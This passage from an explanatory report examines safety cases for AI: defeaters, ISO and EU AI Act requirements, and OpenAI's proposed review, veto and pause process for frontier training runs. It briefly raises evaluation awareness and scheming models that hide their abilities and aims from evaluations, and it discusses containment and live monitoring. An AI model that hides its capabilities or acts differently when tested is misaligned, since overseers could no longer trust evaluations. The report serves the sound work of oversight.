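| Argument | The test approaches are a random sample of approaches on these routes, so the number of misses limits the failure rate |
| Evidence | 30,000 test approaches without a miss, and records of how engineers drew them |
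| Known weaknesses | Few approaches in fog, and one person checked the labels |
| Expiry | New weights, a new camera, a new route, or any missed stop sign in use |

The argument needs as much scrutiny as the evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues add a "side claim" to each step that justifies moving from the evidence to the conclusion. In the example, the side claim is that the sampling was random.

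They also list defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, such as a series of missed signs on one of the listed routes. An undercutting defeater only removes support for the claim. For example, if many of the test approaches turn out to be in the training data, the classifier may still be as good as claimed, but the test is no longer evidence that it is. Evaluation awareness is an undercutting defeater for almost any behavioural test of a capable model. It directly affects the kind of case in Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024), which relies on evaluations to argue that a model is not hiding its abilities and aims.

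*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* warns that asking people to build an argument for safety can encourage motivated reasoning. It also quotes Joshua Clymer, who thinks most of the value of safety cases comes from clearer thinking. Writing them made him aware of problems too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in deployment. One way to limit the bias is to have someone else write a case against the claim, which Bloomfield and colleagues suggest as a way to find defeaters.

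The method is also immature for the most advanced models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that best practices did not yet exist and that nobody knew how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with more dangerous capabilities.

### Standards and law

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) apply to road vehicles. ISO 26262 deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems, ISO 21448 with hazards that arise when nothing is broken, and ISO/PAS 8800 with AI components. In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act sets legal requirements for high-risk AI systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary draft in 2026, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.)

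| Document | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Analyse hazards, assign a risk level, show that safety mechanisms handle faults, and write a safety case. Fault injection is among the recommended tests. |
| ISO 21448 | Look for conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, and show that the remaining risk from known and unknown scenarios is acceptable |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Set safety requirements for the AI component and its data, build an assurance argument, and monitor the component in use |
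| Article 15 | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, and state its accuracy in the instructions |
| NIST draft | State objectives, construct evaluations for the context, apply measurements, and question the resulting evidence |

On the delivery vehicle, the flipped bit falls mainly under ISO 26262 and the fog under ISO 21448. ISO/PAS 8800 links the two standards for the neural network, whose mistakes may come from hardware, its training data or the limits of what it has learned. ISO 26262 has numerical targets for random hardware failures, but none of the five documents sets an acceptable error rate for a network that reads signs, so the developer has to propose and defend one.

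Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, as well as attacks such as poisoned training data and adversarial examples. It does not prescribe a test method. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. In effect, this rule sets when test evidence expires, though people could disagree about whether a new prompt or model version is a substantial modification.

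The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the EU had postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Article 15 mostly does not apply directly to road vehicles because separate EU legislation governs them.

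### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. A safety case usually concerns a finished system, but a training run changes the model at every step, so the case has to cover versions that don't exist yet. Tests of an earlier version support the case only if there is a reason to expect later versions to behave similarly, and that reason may no longer hold once the model gains new abilities.

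The documentation would cover training against misbehaviour, containment, and live monitoring. 卜 describes the review process in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Another member of the team looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect. Training also pauses automatically when nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

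The dissenting report and the pause plan address motivated reasoning and evidence that no longer applies. But everyone with a veto works for the company that wants the model. The guidelines also cover only RL training, not deployment. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage.

Outside assessors add some independence. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish findings based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI attests to them or Apollo can establish them independently. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but considers it weaker than the employee-level access that OpenAI's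 chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

According to InfoCom, OpenAI's leaders went further on December 1 and proposed that companies show adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. They suggested basing the thresholds on perplexity and other evaluations. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. If perplexity were the only trigger, a model could become much more capable through better reasoning without anyone having to renew its safety case.
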